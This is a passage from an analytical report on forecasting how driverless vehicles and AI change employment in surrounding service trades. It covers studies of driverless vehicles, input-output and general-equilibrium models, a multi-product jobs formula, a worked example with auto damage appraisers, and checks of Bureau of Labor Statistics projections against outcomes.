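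The same reasoning does not apply to the projections for 2025 to 2035, because Aurora now hauls freight in driverless trucks in Texas and California has lifted its ban on them. Salman's data on new truck licences also suggest that some effects can appear before the trucks arrive.

Even so, a projection that ignored driverless trucks until 2035 might not be far wrong about drivers. In the 2018 simulation described in the next part of this section, the stage at which trucks run alone on restricted routes removes only a tenth of the jobs that full automation would. In the faster scenario, this stage removes about 100,000 of 1.5 million heavy truck driver jobs, or 6.5%. The Bureau's projection for film processors missed by far more than that, even though it included an adjustment.

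### Studies of driverless vehicles

The few well-known forecasts that include repair and enforcement work are about driverless vehicles, and the reasons for including it vary considerably from study to study.

#### The Commerce Department's count

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) found that 15.5 million American workers, about one in nine, were in occupations that driverless vehicles could affect. Of these, 3.8 million were motor vehicle operators, who mainly drive people or goods. The remaining 11.7 million were "other on-the-job drivers", such as first responders, building workers, repairers and home care aides, who drive to reach a work site or deliver a service.

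The larger group is made up of workers who drive as part of their jobs. It is not a count of the service jobs around vehicles. An appliance repairer is on the list because the repairer drives to customers' homes, and driverless vans would not make washing machines break less often. The Department thought that many in this group could benefit through higher productivity and better working conditions, so adding the two groups and calling the total "jobs at risk" misreads the study. The count also includes no estimate of how many jobs would be lost or when.

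#### The 2018 simulation

In *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*, Groshen, Helper and colleagues (2018) started from the Department's list. They kept the occupations that driverless vehicles might eliminate and set aside 7.7 million workers, such as visiting nurses and estate agents, whose duties would only change. Then they asked industry experts what share of each remaining occupation would disappear once driverless vehicles had fully spread. Their 2019 brief's estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 million lost jobs comes from this work.

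The forecast uses separate scenarios for cars and trucks. In one car scenario, fleets own most driverless cars, and in the other, households do. The table gives the job losses at full adoption, in thousands, before allowing for people who would have left their jobs anyway.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2016 | Lost if fleets own the cars | Lost if households own the cars | Lost to fast adoption of trucks |
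|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 3,293 | 287 | 137 | 1,588 |
| Car mechanics | 711 | 356 | 356 | 71 |
| Car body repairers | 116 | 58 | 58 | 6 |
| Police patrol officers and supervisors | 776 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Vehicle service attendants | 57 | 34 | 23 | 0 |
| Parking attendants | 48 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Auto damage appraisers | 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Other occupations | 1,147 | 105 | 104 | 48 |
| Total | 6,162 | 907 | 745 | 1,756 |

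In both car scenarios, mechanics alone lose more jobs than all drivers. The surrounding trades account for more than half of the losses if fleets own the cars and about two thirds if households do. A forecast that counted only drivers would show 287,000 lost jobs instead of 907,000 in one scenario and 137,000 instead of 745,000 in the other. Trucks are different because so many people drive them for a living and mechanics lose only a tenth of their jobs.

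Groshen and colleagues call the shares "admittedly speculative", and the identity for service workers gives reasons to doubt some of them. Mechanics lose 50% in both car scenarios, but the percentages should differ because in the fleet scenario people own fewer cars, more of the cars are electric, and companies service them centrally. Norway's car trade association also assumes a loss of half for an old electric car, but a driverless petrol car would still need oil changes.

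The figures for crash work don't fit together either. Body repairers lose 50% of their jobs and appraisers 25%, although both depend on the same damaged cars. If body shops still spent as long on each car, appraisers would have to spend 50% longer on each one (0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5). It seems more likely that they would spend less time, now that software estimates damage from photographs.

The fleet scenario's total depends partly on a guess that mechanics would lose 50% of their jobs. If they lost 25% instead, the total would fall by 178,000, or a fifth. The experts' opinions are therefore better evidence that repair work matters than of how many repair jobs will be lost.

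The list also omits some affected occupations. Driving instructors appear as an example but have no row in the calculation. Licensing staff are missing too, as are claims adjusters, who outnumber appraisers by more than twenty to one. The simulation applies the same timetable of job losses to every occupation, including mechanics and drivers, though Groshen and colleagues recognise that the real timing could differ. It also leaves out local shops that lose customers when drivers lose their pay, which the researchers call a clear source of underestimation.

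They also describe new jobs at length, from traffic technicians to aides who help elderly passengers, but do not count them. The total is a gross loss, so it is not directly comparable with the Bureau's projections, which are net of gains elsewhere.

The Oregon Employment Department (2019) made a similar count. It estimated that driverless vehicles would affect 41,500 to 47,200 jobs in the state, in driving and in what it calls secondary occupations. Like Groshen and colleagues, it did not count new occupations, which it left to future research.

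### When leaving out indirect effects is reasonable

Forecasters mainly defend leaving these effects out by saying that the effects are too uncertain to estimate and that gains in some places may cancel losses in others.

Uncertainty is a good reason not to adjust a forecast when even the direction of the effect is unclear. Driver assistance in ordinary cars, for example, means fewer crashes but longer repairs. These could roughly offset each other in body shops, so the Bureau would gain little by adjusting its figures. Timing can be just as uncertain, as it was for driverless trucks in the 2010s.

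Forecasters have a weaker case for leaving out an effect when they know its direction and are unsure only of its size. Leaving it out amounts to estimating it at zero, which is a poor estimate when nearly all the plausible values lie on one side. If most people travelled in driverless cars, for example, there would almost certainly be fewer driving tests. A forecaster who can't tell whether the number would fall by 30% or 80% can publish that range instead of omitting the effect.

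There is good evidence that job gains offset job losses nationally over several decades. Autor and Salomons found that jobs in other industries more than replaced those lost where productivity rose. Leaving mechanics and examiners out of a forecast of national employment may do little harm when the economy is healthy, because most of them will eventually do other work.

Job gains and losses can cancel out in an overall total, but that does not help with a forecast for one occupation or one town. For example, diesel locomotives created jobs for electricians, but those jobs did not help Caliente's homeowners.

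The purpose of the forecast therefore matters more than the size of the omitted effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the users of its projections as students, parents, jobseekers, career counsellors and the state agencies that plan training. They want to know about particular occupations, often in a particular state. Knowing that the national total will be about the same does not help a 17-year-old choose between courses in gearbox repair and electrical work.

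## How to model the indirect effects

Forecasting surrounding service work requires finding the affected trades and then estimating how many jobs each one gains or loses. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) offers a procedure for finding the trades, written for people who build or buy AI systems and know no economics.

### Seven questions about one product

The procedure starts with the workers a new system replaces, then moves outwards to the rest of the economy. Klinova and Korinek try it on customer service chatbots and on driverless vehicles that deliver groceries.

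| Question | Chatbots | Driverless grocery delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: who loses work? | Customer service staff, with large centres in the US, India and the Philippines | Delivery workers, often self-employed, and households that did their own shopping unpaid |
| Direct: who gains work? | Engineers, sales staff and product managers, but probably fewer people | Similar staff at the vehicle makers, and "pickers" who assemble and load orders |
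| Demand: will people buy more? | Perhaps, if the company lowers its prices | More deliveries, but hardly more groceries |
| Vertical: what happens to suppliers? | They sell fewer workstations and less office space, unless the company grows | Little |
| Horizontal: what happens to substitutes? | Competitors may lose customers | Car sales and public transport may shrink |
| Horizontal: what happens to complements? | Nothing significant | Small vendors outside shops may lose some trade |
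| How do wages adjust? | Down for less skilled workers, up for AI engineers | Similar, but milder if drivers become pickers |

Klinova and Korinek ask what kind of workers each effect reaches and where they live, because a new job in another city that requires a degree doesn't help a laid-off call-centre worker. The answers show the direction of each effect but not its size. Anyone using the method may skip a step if its effect seems too small to investigate.

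The step on complements covers most surrounding service work, and Klinova and Korinek expect it to have little effect in either example. That seems right for chatbots, since people rarely buy anything else to go with a customer service call. It is less convincing for groceries, because Klinova and Korinek expect households that stop driving to the shop to buy fewer cars, but don't consider what that would mean for repairs, tyres, fuel and insurance.

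Suppose grocery shopping accounts for 5% of the miles people drive, a fifth of households switch to delivery, and delivery vehicles drive half as many miles to serve them. Private cars then cover 1% fewer miles, and all vehicles together cover 0.5% fewer. If repair work follows miles, the United States needs about 4,000 fewer mechanics out of 805,600. That is a small change for the trade, but it affects many more jobs than those of a few vendors outside supermarkets. Neighbourhood garages lose about twice as much work as the trade as a whole, because the delivery company probably services its own vehicles.

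With other products, the effect on surrounding jobs can be larger than the direct effect. When Groshen and colleagues simulated driverless cars, mechanics lost more jobs than all drivers did. An analyst who skips the indirect effects because they look minor is relying on a guess, so it is safer to make a rough calculation like this one first.

### Input-output models

The question about suppliers is the easiest to answer with numbers, because governments publish input-output tables. Guaderrama, Meyer and colleagues explain the basic quantity, the direct input coefficient, in a University of Idaho primer. This coefficient is the number of cents an industry spends on an input to produce a dollar of its own output.

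In an invented economy with two industries, haulage firms spend 20 cents on vehicle repair for each dollar of haulage they sell. Repair shops spend 10 cents on haulage, to have parts delivered, for each dollar of repairs. If customers order an extra $100 million of haulage, the haulage firms buy $20 million of repairs. The repair shops buy $2 million of haulage to do that work, which requires another $0.4 million of repairs, and so on in ever smaller rounds.

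The economist Wassily Leontief found a way to add up all the rounds at once:

total output = (I − A)⁻¹ × final demand

A is the table of input coefficients, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and final demand is what households, governments, investors and foreign customers buy. The term (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. With two industries, it comes from dividing by 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.98:

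| Output needed | Per $1 of final demand for haulage | Per $1 of final demand for repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Haulage | 1 ÷ 0.98 = $1.020 | 0.10 ÷ 0.98 = $0.102 |
| Repairs | 0.20 ÷ 0.98 = $0.204 | 1 ÷ 0.98 = $1.020 |

The order therefore raises haulage output by $102.0 million and repair output by $20.4 million. If haulage employs 5 people per million dollars of output and repair employs 8, the order supports 510 haulage jobs and 163 repair jobs. Counting only the haulage firms' own work on the order would give 500 jobs.

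The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a larger version of this calculation for its projections, with about 300 industries and a second table that records which industries make which products.

#### Fixed proportions

The calculation assumes that haulage firms always spend 20 cents of each dollar on repairs. If they buy trucks that need half as much repair work, the coefficient falls to 0.10, and the same $100 million order supports $10.1 million of repairs and 81 repair jobs instead of 163. The old table would still give 163 until someone found out that the new trucks need fewer repairs and changed the coefficient, as the Bureau's staff do when they see input patterns shifting.

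*Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis* (Bess and Ambargis, 2011) lists other assumptions behind the regional models of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, where both worked. The models assume that prices and wages stay the same however much demand grows, and that jobs rise in proportion to output. In practice, an amusement park that sells more tickets after installing a rollercoaster may not need more staff. The results also don't show when the effects will happen, because nothing in the models determines how long the adjustment takes.

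For these reasons, many analysts treat input-output results as upper bounds. That is reasonable for a new factory's suppliers but not for the trades around a product, because the model can leave out their gains and losses completely.

#### Purchases that households make separately

An input-output table counts a taxi firm's insurance as an input to its rides, but it doesn't link a family's car to the insurance on it. If an analyst cuts car sales by 10%, the model reduces the output of steel and car parts but doesn't change car insurance.

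The result can even have the wrong sign. Suppose 1,000 families each pay $1,500 a year to insure their cars, then give up the cars and ride in robotaxis instead. The robotaxi company pays $300,000 a year to insure the vehicles that serve them. Insurers lose $1.2 million a year, because the families have stopped paying $1.5 million. An analyst who enters only the new spending on rides will find that insurers gain $300,000, so the analyst also has to lower the families' insurance spending by hand.

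Some versions of the model also include what workers buy with their wages, but that spending depends on income, not on what people own. Guaderrama and colleagues explain that ownership is missing because the tables record flows of money over a period and usually leave out stocks, which are amounts that exist at one moment. The installed base is a stock, so a table of a year's spending on cars does not show how many are on the road.

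Adding time to the model does not solve this problem. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) simulates 64 industries month by month through the pandemic. When hotels close, they stop buying food, drink and laundry services, and their laid-off staff spend less everywhere, which puts other firms out of business. The simulation can trace laundries' losses to the hotel closures because hotels pay laundries. Guests pay for taxis and museums themselves, so the input-output table has no link from hotels to either.

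### What general-equilibrium models add

In a general-equilibrium model, prices, wages and spending adjust to one another. REMI, the model California used to assess its electric car rule, works this way.

REMI's *Model Equations* (2021) illustrates the difference with a subsidised grocery store. If residents already buy 95% of their groceries locally, the new store takes most of its sales from existing ones, so the area gains only a fraction of the new store's jobs. A standard input-output model would count all of those jobs as gains. In REMI's model, wages also rise when workers are scarce, people move to places with more jobs, and firms lose customers when their costs go up. Unlike a standard input-output model, it gives results for each year.

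REMI calculates household spending on each category of goods from population, age, region, income and relative prices, then adds any amount the analyst enters. The equation has no term for the number of cars, their age or how often they crash. If cars crash half as often, modeled spending on body shops stays the same until the analyst enters a reduction.

California's staff entered such figures for maintenance, and *Economic Impacts of Advanced Clean Cars II* (Oliver and Porzio, 2023) shows that they did the same for hospitals. They expected cleaner air to reduce admissions, so they moved some household spending from hospitals to other industries. The results include the effect on hospital jobs only because staff thought to add it.

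A general-equilibrium model is most useful after the analyst has estimated how much service work will change. It can then show where customers spend their savings and what happens to wages. These adjustments are sometimes large enough to reverse the conclusion of a study of one industry. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) illustrates this with a model, rather than measurements, of a developing economy in which AI becomes cheaper. In a calculation without feedback, formal employment falls once the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers exceeds 1. With feedback, that threshold is higher, because cheaper AI also encourages firms to invest, and the extra equipment makes workers more valuable.

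Bess and Ambargis point out that models with flexible prices are so complex that they usually include little industry detail. California's version of the REMI model treated car repair as a single industry, so a change that ruined exhaust fitters but didn't affect tyre fitters would appear as a modest average effect across all car repair.

### A formula for trades that serve several products

The basic identity for service workers covers one product, but most trades serve several. A garage may look after private cars, delivery vans and farm machinery, and the number of each can change differently. The extended formula compares each quantity with its starting value, so 0.95 means a 5% fall:

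new jobs ÷ old jobs = own automation × the sum, over all products, of (share of revenue × installed base × service intensity × labour hours per service)

"Own automation" is the saving from tools that the trade uses on every product, such as diagnostic software. To avoid counting the same saving twice, labour hours per service should include only changes that come from the product, such as a part that is harder to reach. The formula assumes that each person works the same number of hours a year as before.

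When the changes are small, a simpler version is nearly as good. For each product, add the percentage changes in installed base, service intensity and hours, and multiply the total by the product's share of revenue. Then sum the results across products and add the percentage change from the trade's own automation.

Here is an invented repair trade, whose own software cuts hours by 4%:

| Product | Share of revenue | Installed base | Service intensity | Hours per service | Contribution to jobs |
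|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars | 60% | −5% | −20% | +10% | −9% |
| Delivery vans | 30% | +20% | 0% | 0% | +6% |
| Farm machinery | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The simple version gives −9 + 6 − 4 = −7%, and the exact one gives −7.7%. A forecaster who looked only at private cars would have expected a 16% fall before allowing for the software.

Revenue is a convenient weight because businesses record it, but hours of work would be more accurate. If private cars bring in 60% of revenue but take 70% of the hours, and vans take only 20% of the hours, the trade loses 11% of its jobs instead of 7.7%. Weighting by revenue is least accurate where one product needs expensive parts and another needs a lot of labour.

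### One hundred damage appraisers

Auto damage appraisers depend almost entirely on crashes, which makes them a good trade for trying out the formula. Suppose an area has 100 of them, and over ten years three things change:

- Driverless cars take over 10% of miles and have 80% fewer claims per mile. Total claims per mile fall to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.92 of their old level.
- Software that estimates damage from photographs cuts the hours per claim by 15%, to 0.85.
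- People travel more, so total miles grow by 3%, to 1.03.

The area then needs 100 × 0.92 × 0.85 × 1.03 ≈ 81 appraisers. The remaining claims may also be harder, because more of the damaged cars have cameras and radar behind the bumper. If that adds 10% to the hours per claim, the area needs about 89 appraisers. An analyst should add the 10% only if the 15% saving comes from a test on simpler cars, because a saving that insurers measured on all their current claims already reflects some of the difficulty.

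All of these inputs are uncertain. The table starts from the result of 89 and changes one input at a time, keeping the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Appraisers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved by software | 15% | 5% to 40% | 99 to 63 |
| Driverless share of miles | 10% | 0% to 30% | 96 to 73 |
| Extra hours for harder claims | 10% | 0% to 25% | 81 to 101 |
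| Growth in miles | 3% | 0% to 10% | 86 to 95 |
| Fewer claims per driverless mile | 80% | 68% to 88% | 90 to 88 |

The saving from software affects the result most. This depends partly on the width of the range, but software still has the largest effect when every input changes by ten percentage points. Raising the saving from 15% to 25% removes about 10 more appraisers, while raising the driverless share of miles from 10% to 20% removes about 8.

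The claim rate of driverless cars has little effect on the result here, although researchers have measured it more carefully than any other input. Estimates range from the fall in crashes that Teoh and colleagues found to the fall in property damage claims in the Swiss Re study. Switching from one to the other changes the result by two appraisers, because humans still drive 90% of miles. If driverless cars covered 30% of miles, it would change the result by about six.

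The range for software is wide because the evidence is mixed. The Bureau projects a 9% fall in appraisers over ten years, but Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* reports an analysis by the jobs site Glassdoor in which employment in the claims adjusting industry fell by about 21% in the year to May 2026. Employment at insurers and related businesses as a whole fell by 2.5%. AI may not explain the whole fall in claims adjusting, because that industry is mostly firms that handle claims for insurers, and their work can vary with the weather or with an insurer's decision to use its own staff. The fall is still a reason not to rule out a saving of 40%.

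#### Giving a range

The area needs 44 appraisers if every input takes the value in its range that is worst for jobs, and 131 if every input takes the best value. Both results are unlikely, because the five inputs would have to be all at their worst or all at their best.

A more useful method is to have a computer pick a random value for each input from its range, calculate the result and repeat this thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, about eight in ten results fall between roughly 65 and 100 appraisers. The median is about 80, well below 89, because the ranges for software and driverless cars extend further towards job losses than towards gains.

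The inputs probably aren't independent. Rapid AI progress would likely improve both the software that drives cars and the software that estimates damage, so large job losses from each would tend to occur together. Allowing for this widens the range. A forecaster could publish the range with a sentence on what would push the outcome to either end, which is more informative than a single figure of 89.

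### When the jobs go

The ten-year result doesn't show the order in which the changes happen. Suppose insurers get the whole software saving within three years, while driverless cars spread more slowly and cover 0.5% of miles after three years, 2% after five and 10% after ten. Miles and extra hours grow steadily to their final values.

On that timetable the area needs 88 appraisers after three years, 89 after five and 89 after ten. All the loss comes by year three, and after that harder claims and extra miles offset the spread of driverless cars. Extending the trend of the first three years would give about 60 appraisers by year ten.

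The speed also determines whether anyone is laid off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected openings imply that about 5.5% of adjusters and appraisers leave each year. At that rate, about 16 of the 100 appraisers leave in three years. Employers can therefore cut 12 jobs without layoffs by hiring about four people instead of 16. Newcomers bear almost the whole loss, which fits the fall in entry-level hiring that Insurance Business describes. If insurers got the full saving in one year, 15 jobs would disappear but only five or six people would leave, so nine or ten would be laid off.

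Klinova and Korinek's last question, on wages, also depends on speed. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, estimates how readily American workers change occupation when pay changes. In the short run the elasticity is only 0.07, so a 10% fall in an occupation's relative pay reduces its workforce by less than 1%. One reason is that AI tends to affect occupations that need similar skills, so demand is also falling for the jobs a worker could most easily move to.

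Fan also simulates the adjustment over time. With gradual automation, like that of past decades, workers who change occupation recover about half of the lost wages. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, they would at first recover only about a third. Fan studied occupations that machines affect directly, but the same problem could arise in the jobs around a product. A gearbox specialist's easiest move is to another kind of engine work, which electric cars also reduce. For the first few years, a forecast of job numbers alone could therefore miss much of the loss, because people stay in the trade and earn less.

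### Testing a forecast against the past

A forecaster can test a method by applying it to a past decade, using only the data available at the start, and comparing the result with what happened. The test should also include a forecast from a simple rule, because a method that can't beat that isn't worth the extra work.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its own projections against what happened. According to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, BLS correctly predicted whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86% of the time for 2014 to 2024, and the same publication for 2012 to 2022 gives 77%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because most groups grow. From 2014 to 2024, 18 of the 22 major groups did, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82% of the time. It is harder to predict which occupations will grow faster than the economy, and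 BLS was right about that 52% of the time for 2008 to 2018.

A simple alternative to the Bureau's projections is to assume that each occupation keeps its share of all jobs. In the 2014–24 test, the Bureau's projections were more accurate for 475 detailed occupations and the simple rule was more accurate for 345. Added over all occupations, the Bureau's errors in job shares were 7% smaller. For installation, maintenance and repair workers, the group that includes mechanics, the simple rule was only very slightly more accurate.

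BLS did much better on "other services", the sector that includes car repair. It projected 6.66 million jobs there in 2024, and the actual number was 6.62 million, an error of 0.7% compared with 6.1% for a simple trend projection. However, the sector also includes hairdressers, laundries and religious organisations, so errors in one trade can cancel errors in another. *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, published by BLS, explains that the agency tests its industry projections only for major sectors, not for the roughly 300 industries within them. BLS therefore publishes no accuracy score for car repair.

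A forecast of indirect effects should be compared with a second baseline, the same forecast without those effects. For film processors, that baseline assumes that nothing changes. The Bureau's adjustment for digital cameras reduced the baseline's error by about a third. One trade is too few to judge a method, and the test should also include trades that people expected to shrink but that didn't.

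Scoring each input separately also helps, because a total can be right by accident. In the appraiser example, a software saving of 25% and 25% more hours for harder claims would leave 89 appraisers, the same number as the central values. A forecaster could get both inputs badly wrong and still look accurate, but the next forecast would probably fail.

#### Counts that are too rough

For small occupations, the official count may be too uncertain to test a model against. Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys found 19,310 auto damage appraisers in the *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, 12,900 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, and 10,950 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. The Bureau counted 8,670 in May 2023, but its projections start from 13,500 in 2025.

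The early figure has a margin of error of about 30% either way, so the fall from 1999 to 2005 could be much smaller than it looks. The rise of more than half since 2023 is too large to be sampling error. The 2025 figure includes self-employed people, but they are only 2% of the total, so a change in how employers or the Bureau classify these workers seems a more likely explanation than a hiring boom. The rise is about four times the loss of 1,200 appraisers that the Bureau projects for the next ten years. Changes to the official list of occupations, most recently in 2018, cause similar problems, and the Bureau has to estimate how the old categories correspond to the new ones.

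### Missing data

The formula needs few numbers for each trade, but several of them are not public:

- **Hours per service, by type and age of product.** Norway's car trade association had to assume these hours for old electric cars, and garages' invoices would show whether it was right.
- **Hours by product within a trade.** Official surveys count mechanics but not how they divide their time between petrol cars, electric cars and vans, so the weights in the formula are guesses.
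- **Claims by type of car.** Insurers know how often cars with automatic braking crash and how long each claim takes, but they have commercial reasons to keep this to themselves.
- **Driverless miles.** Only Waymo publishes enough.
- **Jobs per million dollars of output.** The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes tables of the jobs that each industry supports directly and through its suppliers. It took them down in February 2026 because of an error in the underlying data, according to BLS's *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*, and promised corrected ones with its next projections.

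The appraiser example suggests collecting the hours per claim first, because that figure affects the forecast more than any other. Insurers could probably get it from the records of their estimating software.
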